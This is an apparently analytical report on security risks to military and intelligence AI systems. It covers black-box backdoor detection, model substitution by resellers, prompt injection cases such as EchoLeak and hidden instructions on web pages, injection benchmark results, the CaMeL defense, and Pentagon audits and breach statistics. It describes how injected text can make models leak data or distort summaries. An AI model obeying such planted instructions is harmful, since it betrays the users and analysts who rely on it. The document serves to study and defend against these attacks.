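Some backdoor tests need only questions and answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions, so that the text drifts towards the material used to fine-tune it. A single starting question exposed a backdoor only 19.2 percent of the time. Attempts are not independent, so ten questions cannot be assumed to reach the success rate of about 88 percent that independence would imply, and the method never exposed one model's backdoor. It also raised two false alarms, but a version with shorter chains of questions avoided both and still caught every model that the full version had caught. The method works only if the tester can recognise a malicious answer, and a subtly wrong summary of an intercepted call is harder to spot than a hostile sentence.

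A buyer can instead check each input as it arrives and refuse those that seem to contain a trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) does this by asking a model to justify its answer and checking whether the justification supports the answer. The paper warns that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss too many attacks when users require a low false-alarm rate. An intelligence service that processes a million messages a day would need a very low rate, because even 0.1 percent would hold up 1,000 harmless messages daily.

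Buyers who use an interface also cannot see which model is answering. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified models by the obscure facts they reliably get right or wrong. In controlled tests, their method caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of unchanged models. They then examined 28 services on six commercial platforms and found seven whose answers did not match the advertised model. A reseller may simply have switched to a cheaper model, and a defence contractor would probably face closer scrutiny than these platforms do. But even if an independent laboratory had scanned a supplier's weights and found no backdoor, the buyer would still need evidence that the supplier was running the model that was scanned.

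## Experiments and incidents involving prompt injection

Scanning a model for backdoors does not prevent prompt injection, because the attacker does not need to alter the model, only to have it process malicious text. That text might be in an email, a web page or a captured notebook, and the attacker may have no access to the system.

### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. Some come from the application's developer, some from the user and some from documents the application has fetched. The model uses all of them to predict the next token, and nothing in this process separates instructions from data.

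In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no such separation. Developers can make an attack harder by marking a passage as data or by training a model to give their own instructions priority. But the marks are only more tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions.

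David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can add hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may comply. A recruiter can expect most applicants to be honest, but an intelligence service cannot expect honesty from the people it spies on. They wrote many of the intercepted messages, seized files and web pages that its models read, and they can plant instructions there as easily as false statements.

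An injected instruction can do things that a false statement in a poisoned reference database cannot. For example, it could get a model to leave a name out of a summary even if every document in the archive is accurate. A human analyst who found the same instruction in a captured notebook would take it as a sign that the author had something to hide.

Early research on these attacks assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where someone else's model is likely to retrieve it. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on applications they had built themselves. They found that an attacker might steal data that the model could read, distort its summaries, hide certain sources from the user or make the model unusable. They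 also foresaw emails that would spread from one AI assistant to the next like a computer worm.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but not how often. Greshake and colleagues warned that manipulated summaries are more dangerous when the original is long or in another language, because the user has more trouble checking it. Israeli commanders who read translated intercepts without going through their unit's language staff are in this position.

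### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the worker a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with an email containing injected instructions. The worker who received it did not have to click on anything. The attack took effect when the worker later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Sensitive details from those documents could then reach the attacker. Copilot could read whatever the worker could, so the possible loss depended on the worker's permissions. The email got past several protections, including a Microsoft filter built to detect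 injected instructions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in stages, finishing on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed the flaw on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The public vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), includes an assessment made three days later by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also lists no exploitation. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Because Microsoft ran the servers, it was probably better able than its customers to find traces of an attack.

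Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. EchoLeak targeted a real product, but only the researchers who reported the attack are known to have carried it out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It differed from them mainly in that the victim did not have to click.

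According to Willison, a leak of this sort requires a system that can read private data, reads text from an attacker, and has some way to send data out. An intelligence service's analysis system meets the first two conditions by design. Cutting the system off from the internet removes the most obvious way to send data out, so a leak like EchoLeak should be much harder on a classified network. Isolation does not protect against a false summary, however, because the summary only has to reach the analyst.

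### Injected instructions on the public web

Injected instructions already appear on thousands of web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. Most of the addresses came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they found 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

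Many of the people who wrote the instructions were trying to protect their own sites. About 4,000 instructions were meant to keep AI systems from using a page's content and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. The writers also copied heavily from each other, since 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions.

Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and efforts to steer or deter AI systems. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. The number in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise may be only a few pages.

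Both searches began with known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. EchoLeak's email got past a filter built to catch such attacks and would probably have escaped a phrase search too. A state that wanted to mislead one agency's model would also have little reason to post its instruction on a public website, because it could put the text in messages or documents that it expected the agency to collect. Neither search could have found it there.

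Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. The models complied in up to 8 percent of trials when they received a page as plain text, and smaller models complied most often. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the researchers kept the page's structure, which gives a model clues about the role of each passage. A transcript of an intercepted call has little such structure, so the plain-text rate may better indicate how often models would comply with instructions in one, although the researchers did not test transcripts.

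None of this evidence involves an intelligence or targeting system, since EchoLeak affected an office product and both searches covered public websites. Public accounts of the November 2026 breach of the analysis system the CIA shares with ODNI do not mention an attack on an AI model. As with data poisoning, an agency might never notice an injection, because a name missing from a summary looks like an ordinary mistake.

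### How often current models fail

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several AI developers, the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan took attacks that had worked on a range of models from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents do something harmful, such as leak private data or transfer money.

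Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a prompt injection attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance within 15. For the previous version, Fable 5, the chance within 15 attempts was 6.5 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 percent within 15 attempts, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers succeeded between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison.

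Claude's lower failure rate is probably real, but the exact gap is uncertain because the test conditions differed somewhat. OpenAI's model ran with its safeguards on, while Anthropic's ran without its prompt injection filters. Anthropic's other safety filters were on, and they sent 23 percent of the requests to older Claude models. The companies also used slightly different numbers of attacks.

Fixed collections of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also used a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained the program on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. A separate browser test used attacks developed against an older Claude model.

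| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without / with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success without / with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 of 40 / 18 of 40 |
| Writing code, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 of 40 / 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 of 14 / 2 of 14 |
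| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 of 110 / 0 of 110 |

The coding results are so much worse mainly because another model gave most of the answers. When a filter detects risky cybersecurity content, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 percent of requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have contained easier attacks, since they had not set off the filter. A buyer who relies on Fable 5.1's reputation could still get Opus 4.8's weaknesses, at least when the text resembles hacking.

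Results also vary greatly by type of task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in one coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Fable 5.1, by contrast, is much safer in screen use than in coding.

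If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The observed figure was lower, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable a particular system is, and an agency would have to test its own.

Newer models are not always safer. Researchers writing for the Norwegian institute Simula found that Mythos 5, the sibling of Fable 5, and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. They complained that Anthropic's system card reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The later improvement in Fable 5.1 does not resolve that complaint, which concerns anyone who reads only a card's summary.

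Unlike Gray Swan's program, an enemy of an intelligence service would rarely learn whether an attempt had worked, but it could put an instruction in every message it sent with little effort. The Gray Swan benchmark counts harmful actions such as theft and deletion, so a model could do well on it and still write a misleading summary, which may be the greater danger for an analyst.

### CaMeL

David C advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what it can then do. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs of this kind, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025.

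CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The quarantined model reads untrusted documents but cannot use tools such as email. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, carries out the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

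Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise the latest message from a certain phone and send the summary to the duty officer. The privileged model plans to fetch the message, have the quarantined model summarise it and email the result. If the message contains an instruction to send the summary elsewhere, the quarantined model may try to follow it but cannot send anything. The privileged model never reads the message, so its plan stays the same. If the analyst instead asked the system to reply to an address given in the message, the address would be marked as coming from an untrusted source, and the interpreter could block the reply.

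The CaMeL defense stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. How much it reduces an agent's usefulness is less clear. *Open Challenges* calls its performance "comparable", while Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67 percent of the benchmark's tasks but give no figure for the same agent without CaMeL. If that agent completed 70 percent, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, but if it completed 90 percent, CaMeL reduced the number by about a quarter.

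Tallam and Miller think many of the failures had nothing to do with attacks. By default, CaMeL rejects any action that depends on untrusted data, even if the user wants it and the data are harmless. They propose relaxing the rule for actions that only read open information, asking the user to confirm small changes, and keeping the full checks for anything irreversible. They expect this to raise the completion rate but have not measured the effect in CaMeL. They also warn that people who are asked to confirm too many actions start approving them without reading the requests.

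Using two models also roughly doubles the number of language model calls, which adds expense and delay. Someone has to write and maintain the rules for each tool, which is a large job in an organisation with hundreds of tools. Some leaks remain possible, because an outsider may be able to infer secret data from how long a task takes or whether it produces an error.

CaMeL's most important gap for intelligence work is that it does not check the answer the user reads, so it protects actions much better than conclusions. In the example, it ensures that the summary goes to the duty officer, but a model that has read a hostile message still writes the summary.

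### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that an outsider can cause them to misuse the authority their owner has given them. He recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may reveal them. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop the attacks altogether. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

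In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, also does not expect a permanent fix, because models, their uses and the attacks on them keep changing.

The best evidence for more optimism is how quickly failure rates have fallen, for example from 27.0 to 8.5 percent between two OpenAI models. This is consistent with David C's argument, since he expects developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful. But he doubts they can match the protection that databases get from separating commands and data, which works whatever the attacker writes. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, a patient attacker can still search for an attack that works. However, his argument is about current language models, and it would not necessarily apply to a future kind that processed instructions and data differently.

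He also recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A model reading an intercepted enemy message would have no access to any other secret material. It could summarise the message but could not compare it with drone images or other intercepts, although combining sources is the main purpose of a system such as Maven. An agency could have one model summarise each message in isolation and another compare the summaries, but the second model would still be reading text that the enemy had helped to shape.

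## Audits and official tests of military AI systems

Government auditors and testers can log in to military targeting systems, while outside researchers are limited to attacking systems such as commercial models and office assistants. Most of the weaknesses that auditors and testers have made public are ordinary problems, such as missing logs and out-of-date permissions, that have little to do with how AI models work.

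### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and shows it to commanders in real time. In 2025 the Army gave the weapons company Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

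*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes an internal memo dated September 5, 2025, that reporters obtained. In it, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, assessed its security. According to the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the platform kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws still to be assessed. The raw output of a code scan usually includes flaws that no attacker could use, so the larger counts are weaker evidence than they look.

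The first two faults are worse together. At the NSA, an audit of search records caught one improper search after four days. The NGC2 prototype would have neither blocked nor recorded a similar search. Chiulli wrote that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access", and that the Army therefore had to treat the system as "very high risk". *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau, 2025) reports that Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. Nobody has reported a break-in, but without logs one could have gone unnoticed.

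Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palantir's statement could be true even if the prototype was insecure, because the weakness might lie in another company's application or in how the parts fit together. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking flaws and reducing the risk from them. Neither Garciga nor Anduril denied that the flaws had existed.

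It is less clear how many of the faults the Army fixed, and when. Pomerleau reported that the Army said it had mitigated "several" of the risks. A day later, Collins (2025) made the stronger claim in the trade publication ExecutiveGov that the Army had "resolved" them. Particle.news' machine-written digest, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, reports Garciga as saying that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. If that is accurate, "several" describes the fixes better than "resolved" does.

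The Army continued the programme after the memo. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose the company's Lattice software as the shared data layer for NGC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Palantir remains a partner. The decision extends Anduril's software from the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado to the 25th in Hawaii, where Lockheed Martin had been testing a parallel system. In July some 10,000 people took part in a ten-day exercise with the platform in California. Afterwards Army officials called it "ready to scale", while the 4th Division's commander, Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). The Army has asked for $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2027.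 Its website now lists Chiulli, the memo's author, as acting chief information officer, Garciga's old post.

Officials told reporters at the exercise that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the platform. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that monitoring tools had recently detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they concluded. These measures directly address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. The officials said less about his other two complaints. Soldiers can now log in once instead of retyping long passwords in combat gloves, with further security checks in the background, but the officials did not say whether each user sees only what their clearance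 allows or whether the platform records what they open.

A prototype's faults are weak evidence about the system that soldiers eventually use, because developers build prototypes to test an idea and often add access rules and logging later. Much of the code Chiulli assessed may no longer exist. The later system also has faults that nobody could have found in September 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and each update can introduce a new flaw. Chiulli's remark about haste may now be more relevant than the count of flaws, because it concerned how the Army added software, and an organisation's habits can outlast any version of its code.

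### The Advana audit

Advana is a data repository run by the office of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It collects data on subjects such as logistics, readiness and finance, and gives officials AI tools to analyse it. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 other systems. Its basic task, like Maven's, is to combine data from sources it does not control, though it doesn't propose targets.

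DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), published on May 7 by the Pentagon's inspector general, examined how data enter the repository. The auditors worked from July 2024 to November 2025. They tested 20 security controls on the repository's connections to 387 systems, leaving out 50 financial systems that accounting firms already audit. They assessed 16 controls across the whole repository and four on a sample of three systems, chosen partly for how much data the systems sent and how often people used that data. Five of the 20 controls were not effective.

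| What the auditors checked | What they found | The Pentagon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A written agreement with each source system | 78 of 387 systems had none | Disagreed; wants agreements only for non-standard sharing |
| Access forms for the 29 users with special privileges | 26 did not properly support the access | Agreed to review access; said the forms were four years old |
| Automatic checks that incoming data are complete and valid | None across the repository | Disagreed; said this was the job of the source systems' owners |
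| Automatic error notices to those owners | Owners had to sign up, and the office did not tell them so | Disagreed; said the people who maintain a connection already get notices |

The repository's score of 15 passes out of 20 overstates its security. According to the descriptions in the auditors' list, ten of the 20 controls require only that the office has established a policy and procedures for some area of security. The repository passed all ten of those and failed five of the other ten.

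The faulty access forms are the finding most relevant to insider misuse. The 29 privileged users could change settings or affect how data moved into Advana. Fourteen of them were contractors whose forms gave an expiry date that had passed, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended these dates elsewhere, so some or all of the contractors may still have needed the access. The Pentagon also said that more than 10,000 people can manage connections to Advana, mostly by writing code, and that reviewing them all was impractical. The auditors replied that they had looked only at users with security functions that ordinary users lack. Both points are reasonable, but as a result the audit covered fewer than one in 300 of the people who can bring data in.

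The data checks that were missing matter for integrity, though they would stop accidents better than attacks. Under the standard, a system should test properties such as the length, format and permitted range of each entry. A format check would catch a depot's stock of 4,000 shells entered as "4,00O", with a letter in place of the last zero, but not a figure that someone had changed to 400. Users of the three sampled systems had built their own checks, and the auditors did not test what the other 384 systems did.

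The auditors made 12 recommendations and classed ten as unresolved. The Pentagon disagreed with four of the ten and agreed with five, but in terms the auditors found incomplete. Its reply to the tenth is redacted. One of the four it disagreed with was a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. A deputy undersecretary replied that checking such data was beyond Advana's scope, but acknowledged that most of the department's systems feed into Advana and contain inaccurate and incomplete data. That seems a good reason to warn users. The deadline for further comments was June 8, so the Pentagon may have settled some of these disputes since.

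The auditors found that errors could enter unnoticed, but they could not tell whether any had, because they did not check the data in the source systems or the results that Advana produced. Staff could name only a few cases in which senior leaders routinely relied on the non-financial data, including one about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks.

### The classified evaluation of Maven

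The same inspector general has evaluated at least one part of Maven's history. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, as is its one recommendation, which is still open. The public listing gives little more than this and does not mark the recommendation as "significant". The report's conclusions are not public, and readers cannot tell whether the recommendation concerns security, accuracy or management, or how large a change it would require.

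### What the Pentagon's test office reports

Auditors mostly compare a system with written rules. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, including while friendly hackers attack them. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems could survive enemy action. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack.

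Half of the 12 systems passed, up from 30 percent over the previous nine years, but that is too few systems to establish a trend. If the true pass rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 would pass by chance about one time in eight. In some tests, parts of the system or its network were off limits to the hackers, so a pass may mean only that the parts they attacked held up.

A separate programme within the office sends teams to attack military networks during exercises. It carried out more than 70 assessments that year. In nine of them, teams tested the physical security of military sites, and at several they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the computers inside. The office also reported that its teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This could be because defences have improved or because the teams lack the means to imitate an advanced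 enemy. The office says they need more people, training and tools. It also warns that shared cloud services can concentrate the cyber risks of several missions in one place.

The public report has much less on AI. The programme's summary table lists only one event under AI and machine learning, although others may have involved AI. The office spent the year developing methods. It took part in an October 2024 event that set attacking and defending AI tools against each other, and held three working groups on how to test AI and how to build teams that specialise in attacking it. In March 2025, it sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but its annual report does not summarise the findings. The annual report says the office's cyber testers need more expertise in AI. After a year of this work, the office had published no figure for how often attacks on military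 models succeed.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a project meant to fill this gap. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to create a model team of attackers who would test AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions, combining attacks on the AI with hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's description of the project gives no results for any system. If SABER works as intended, it could provide measurements on equipment that soldiers use, which the laboratory experiments on poisoning and backdoors lack.

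### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He said the office's redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 20 of the 126 posts were vacant, so the number of staff lost was somewhat smaller than the 96 posts cut.

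GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the staff cuts. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

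The office's cyber assessment programme regained a larger share of its posts than the office as a whole. GAO counted ten authorised civilian posts in the programme before the cut, five in June 2025 and nine in January 2026. The whole office had recovered only to 45 posts. Its capacity to test networks may therefore have shrunk much less than its capacity to test other things, though replacements may lack their predecessors' experience.

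The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Fast-track programmes are a larger gap. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" path, which lets the armed forces skip some of the usual steps. Some staff feared that the services might choose this path to avoid testing. Hegseth has defended the general approach by arguing that accepting more risk in buying weapons reduces the risk in using them. That argument is fair for a weapon that arrives years late, but weaker for a flaw that troops would not notice until an enemy exploited it.

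The office's public oversight list from September 2025 includes the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, a ground station that processes sensor data for targeting. Maven, NGC2 and Advana are not on the list. Other bodies test them, and Army Cyber Command assessed NGC2's defences during its trials, but those assessments are done within the service that wants the system.

### What audits catch and miss

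Audits are best at finding faults that have a clear rule and a yes-or-no answer, such as a missing log or an unsigned form. Such faults can matter even when they look trivial. OPM's inspector general had been reporting faults of the same kind for years when hackers stole the clearance files. They also recur. In April 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general (then DoD OIG, now DoW OIG) reported that officials did not consistently collect security statements from outside software suppliers. Five months later, Chiulli complained about unassessed applications. DoW OIG (2026) warned in July that inconsistent scanning of military networks could let an intruder move through them and reach sensitive data.

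An audit of permissions would have missed Jack Teixeira, because he was authorized to have the account he misused. It would also miss most attacks on a model. None of the 20 controls in the Advana audit covers where a model came from or how it behaves, and a poisoned document in the correct format would satisfy all of them. An auditor could check whether a supplier had kept a record of its training data, but to learn whether the model was sound, the auditor would need something like the backdoor scanners, which produce false alarms.

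Audits also go out of date quickly. The Advana auditors used a June 2024 list of systems and published their report almost two years later. By then, some faults had probably gone and others had appeared. NGC2's developers may change more in a month than Advana's did in that time. This is a reason to scan software continuously, as the Army says it now does. But continuous scanning finds known kinds of flaw, and the Army chooses which results to release.

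The published audits are a poor sample of military systems. An inspector general can release most of a report on a repository of logistics data, but the Maven evaluation remains secret, and the NGC2 memo became public only because reporters obtained it. Outsiders therefore know least about the systems closest to targeting and cannot tell whether those systems are better protected than Advana or have the same faults.

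## Estimating the risk from past breaches

Analysts estimate how often intruders exploit a missing log by calculating a base rate from past breaches. An audit can find the missing log, but it can't provide that rate.

### The rate of large personnel breaches

If k events happened in T years, the simplest estimate of the yearly rate is k/T. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in the next t years is exp(−kt/T), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−kt/T).

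Two exposures of more than a million US government personnel records became public in the twelve years from 2015 to 2026: the OPM theft and the intrusion at the Defense Manpower Data Center. At that rate of one every six years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−20/12), or about 81 percent.

Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If breaches happened on average once every 50 years, there would still be about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing two or more in twelve years. If they happened on average three times every five years, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about the same. These rates are roughly the limits of the 95 percent confidence interval, and they widen the 81 percent estimate to a range from 18 percent to over 99 percent. The two cases make a rate of once in a thousand years very unlikely, but they don't narrow the estimate much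 further.

Some evidence supports assuming a constant rate. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) studied US breaches from 2005 to 2015. Breaches of at least 500,000 records followed a Poisson distribution, as independent events do when they occur at a steady rate. They also simulated future breaches and found a 31.6 percent chance that, within a year, hackers or other malicious actors would expose at least 21.5 million records, as many as in OPM's investigation files, at some American organisation. The formula converts this to 68 percent over three years, close to the 67 percent from their simulation. But they noted that very rare events may look Poisson even if another process produces them.

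Starting the count in 2015 biases the estimate upwards, because the OPM theft became public that year. A count that started just afterwards would include one event in about 11 years. The definition of an event affects the estimate even more. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) counts 12.4 breaches a year at US government bodies between 2005 and 2017 that each involved more than 10,000 items of personal information. A tenth of these exceeded 1.3 million items.

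| Event counted | Number seen | Chance of at least one in ten years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of over a million US government personnel records | 2 in 12 years | 81% | 18% to over 99% |
| The same, starting just after the OPM disclosure | 1 in 11 years | 60% | 2% to 99% |
| Theft of security-clearance files | 1 in 12 years | 57% | 2% to 99% |
| Exposure of over a million personnel records, counting OPM's personnel and clearance files as two thefts | 3 in 12 years | 92% | 40% to over 99% |
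| Breach of over 1.3 million items at any US government body | about 16 in 12.7 years | over 99% | over 99% |

The last row includes lost laptops, accidental publication and data about ordinary citizens, so it is a poor guide to espionage. Its interval is narrow only because it counts so many different kinds of incident. The third row is more relevant for an official worried about clearance files, but it provides almost no information.

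All these counts leave out breaches that are still undiscovered or undisclosed. In an older database that Wheatley and his co-authors examined, half of the breaches submitted in late 2012 had happened within the previous 49 days, but a tenth had happened more than 570 days earlier. If two more thefts of personnel records since 2015 were still secret, the true count would be four and the ten-year chance about 96 percent.

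### Why averages understate the next loss

Breaches vary in size far more than most things people are used to averaging, and one can easily be a thousand times as large as another. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) analysed 619 breaches worldwide from January 2007 to April 2015, each of more than 50,000 items. These made up less than a tenth of all the breaches in their data but more than 99 percent of the exposed items.

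They modelled breach sizes with a power law, in which the share of breaches larger than x is roughly proportional to x^−α. The smaller α is, the more common giant breaches are. They estimated that α was about 0.37 in 2015. If breach size had no upper limit, breaches above a given size would be only about 2.3 times as common as breaches above ten times that size. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the total.

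If α is below 1 and breach sizes have no upper limit, the mean is infinite. However many breaches an analyst averages, a later one will eventually be large enough to change the average substantially. Real databases are finite, and the researchers estimated a maximum of about 200 million items, but even with this limit the average of a few cases is misleading. Their figures for 2015 imply that half of large breaches expose fewer than about 300,000 items, while the mean is about 6 million. One in ten exceeds 10 million items, and these breaches account for nearly nine tenths of all items exposed. An organisation that had seen only five large breaches would have a nearly 60 percent chance of never having seen one that big, and would probably expect far too small a loss next time.

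Wheatley and colleagues expected the estimated maximum size of a breach to grow by half in five years, to about 300 million items. But the 2019 follow-up includes a breach of 3 billion, more than a fifth of all the items in its dataset. The researchers had warned that their method could not account for a kind of breach missing from their data, and had given the vast holdings of Facebook and the National Security Agency as examples of what might leak.

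The amount of data a single organisation holds is a better guide to its worst case than its past losses. The Defense Manpower Data Center's intruders had access to files on about 3 million people, but the centre keeps more than 60 million records. The same kind of failure could lead to a breach twenty times as large if intruders gained access to more of its servers.

### Whether breaches are getting larger

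Both teams found that the number of large breaches in the United States was stable, but they disagreed about whether breaches were getting larger. Edwards and colleagues examined 2,253 American breaches of all sizes and found no trend over ten years, even among those of at least 500,000 records. The other team found that α had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means very large breaches had become a bigger share of the total.

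The findings differ partly because one team studied only the United States and the other the whole world, and partly because the teams used different models. Edwards and his co-authors used a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They let its centre move over time but kept its spread fixed, so their model could miss a change in which typical breaches stayed the same size and the largest ones grew. They also checked large breaches separately, but there were only 214 of them, which makes a trend harder to detect.

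They also required more evidence before accepting a trend. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which favors adding a parameter to a model only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. The fall in α in the other team's data would narrowly pass this test, with an improvement of about 7.4 against a penalty of 6.4. Neither team made an obvious mistake. In 2015, the evidence for a trend was not very strong.

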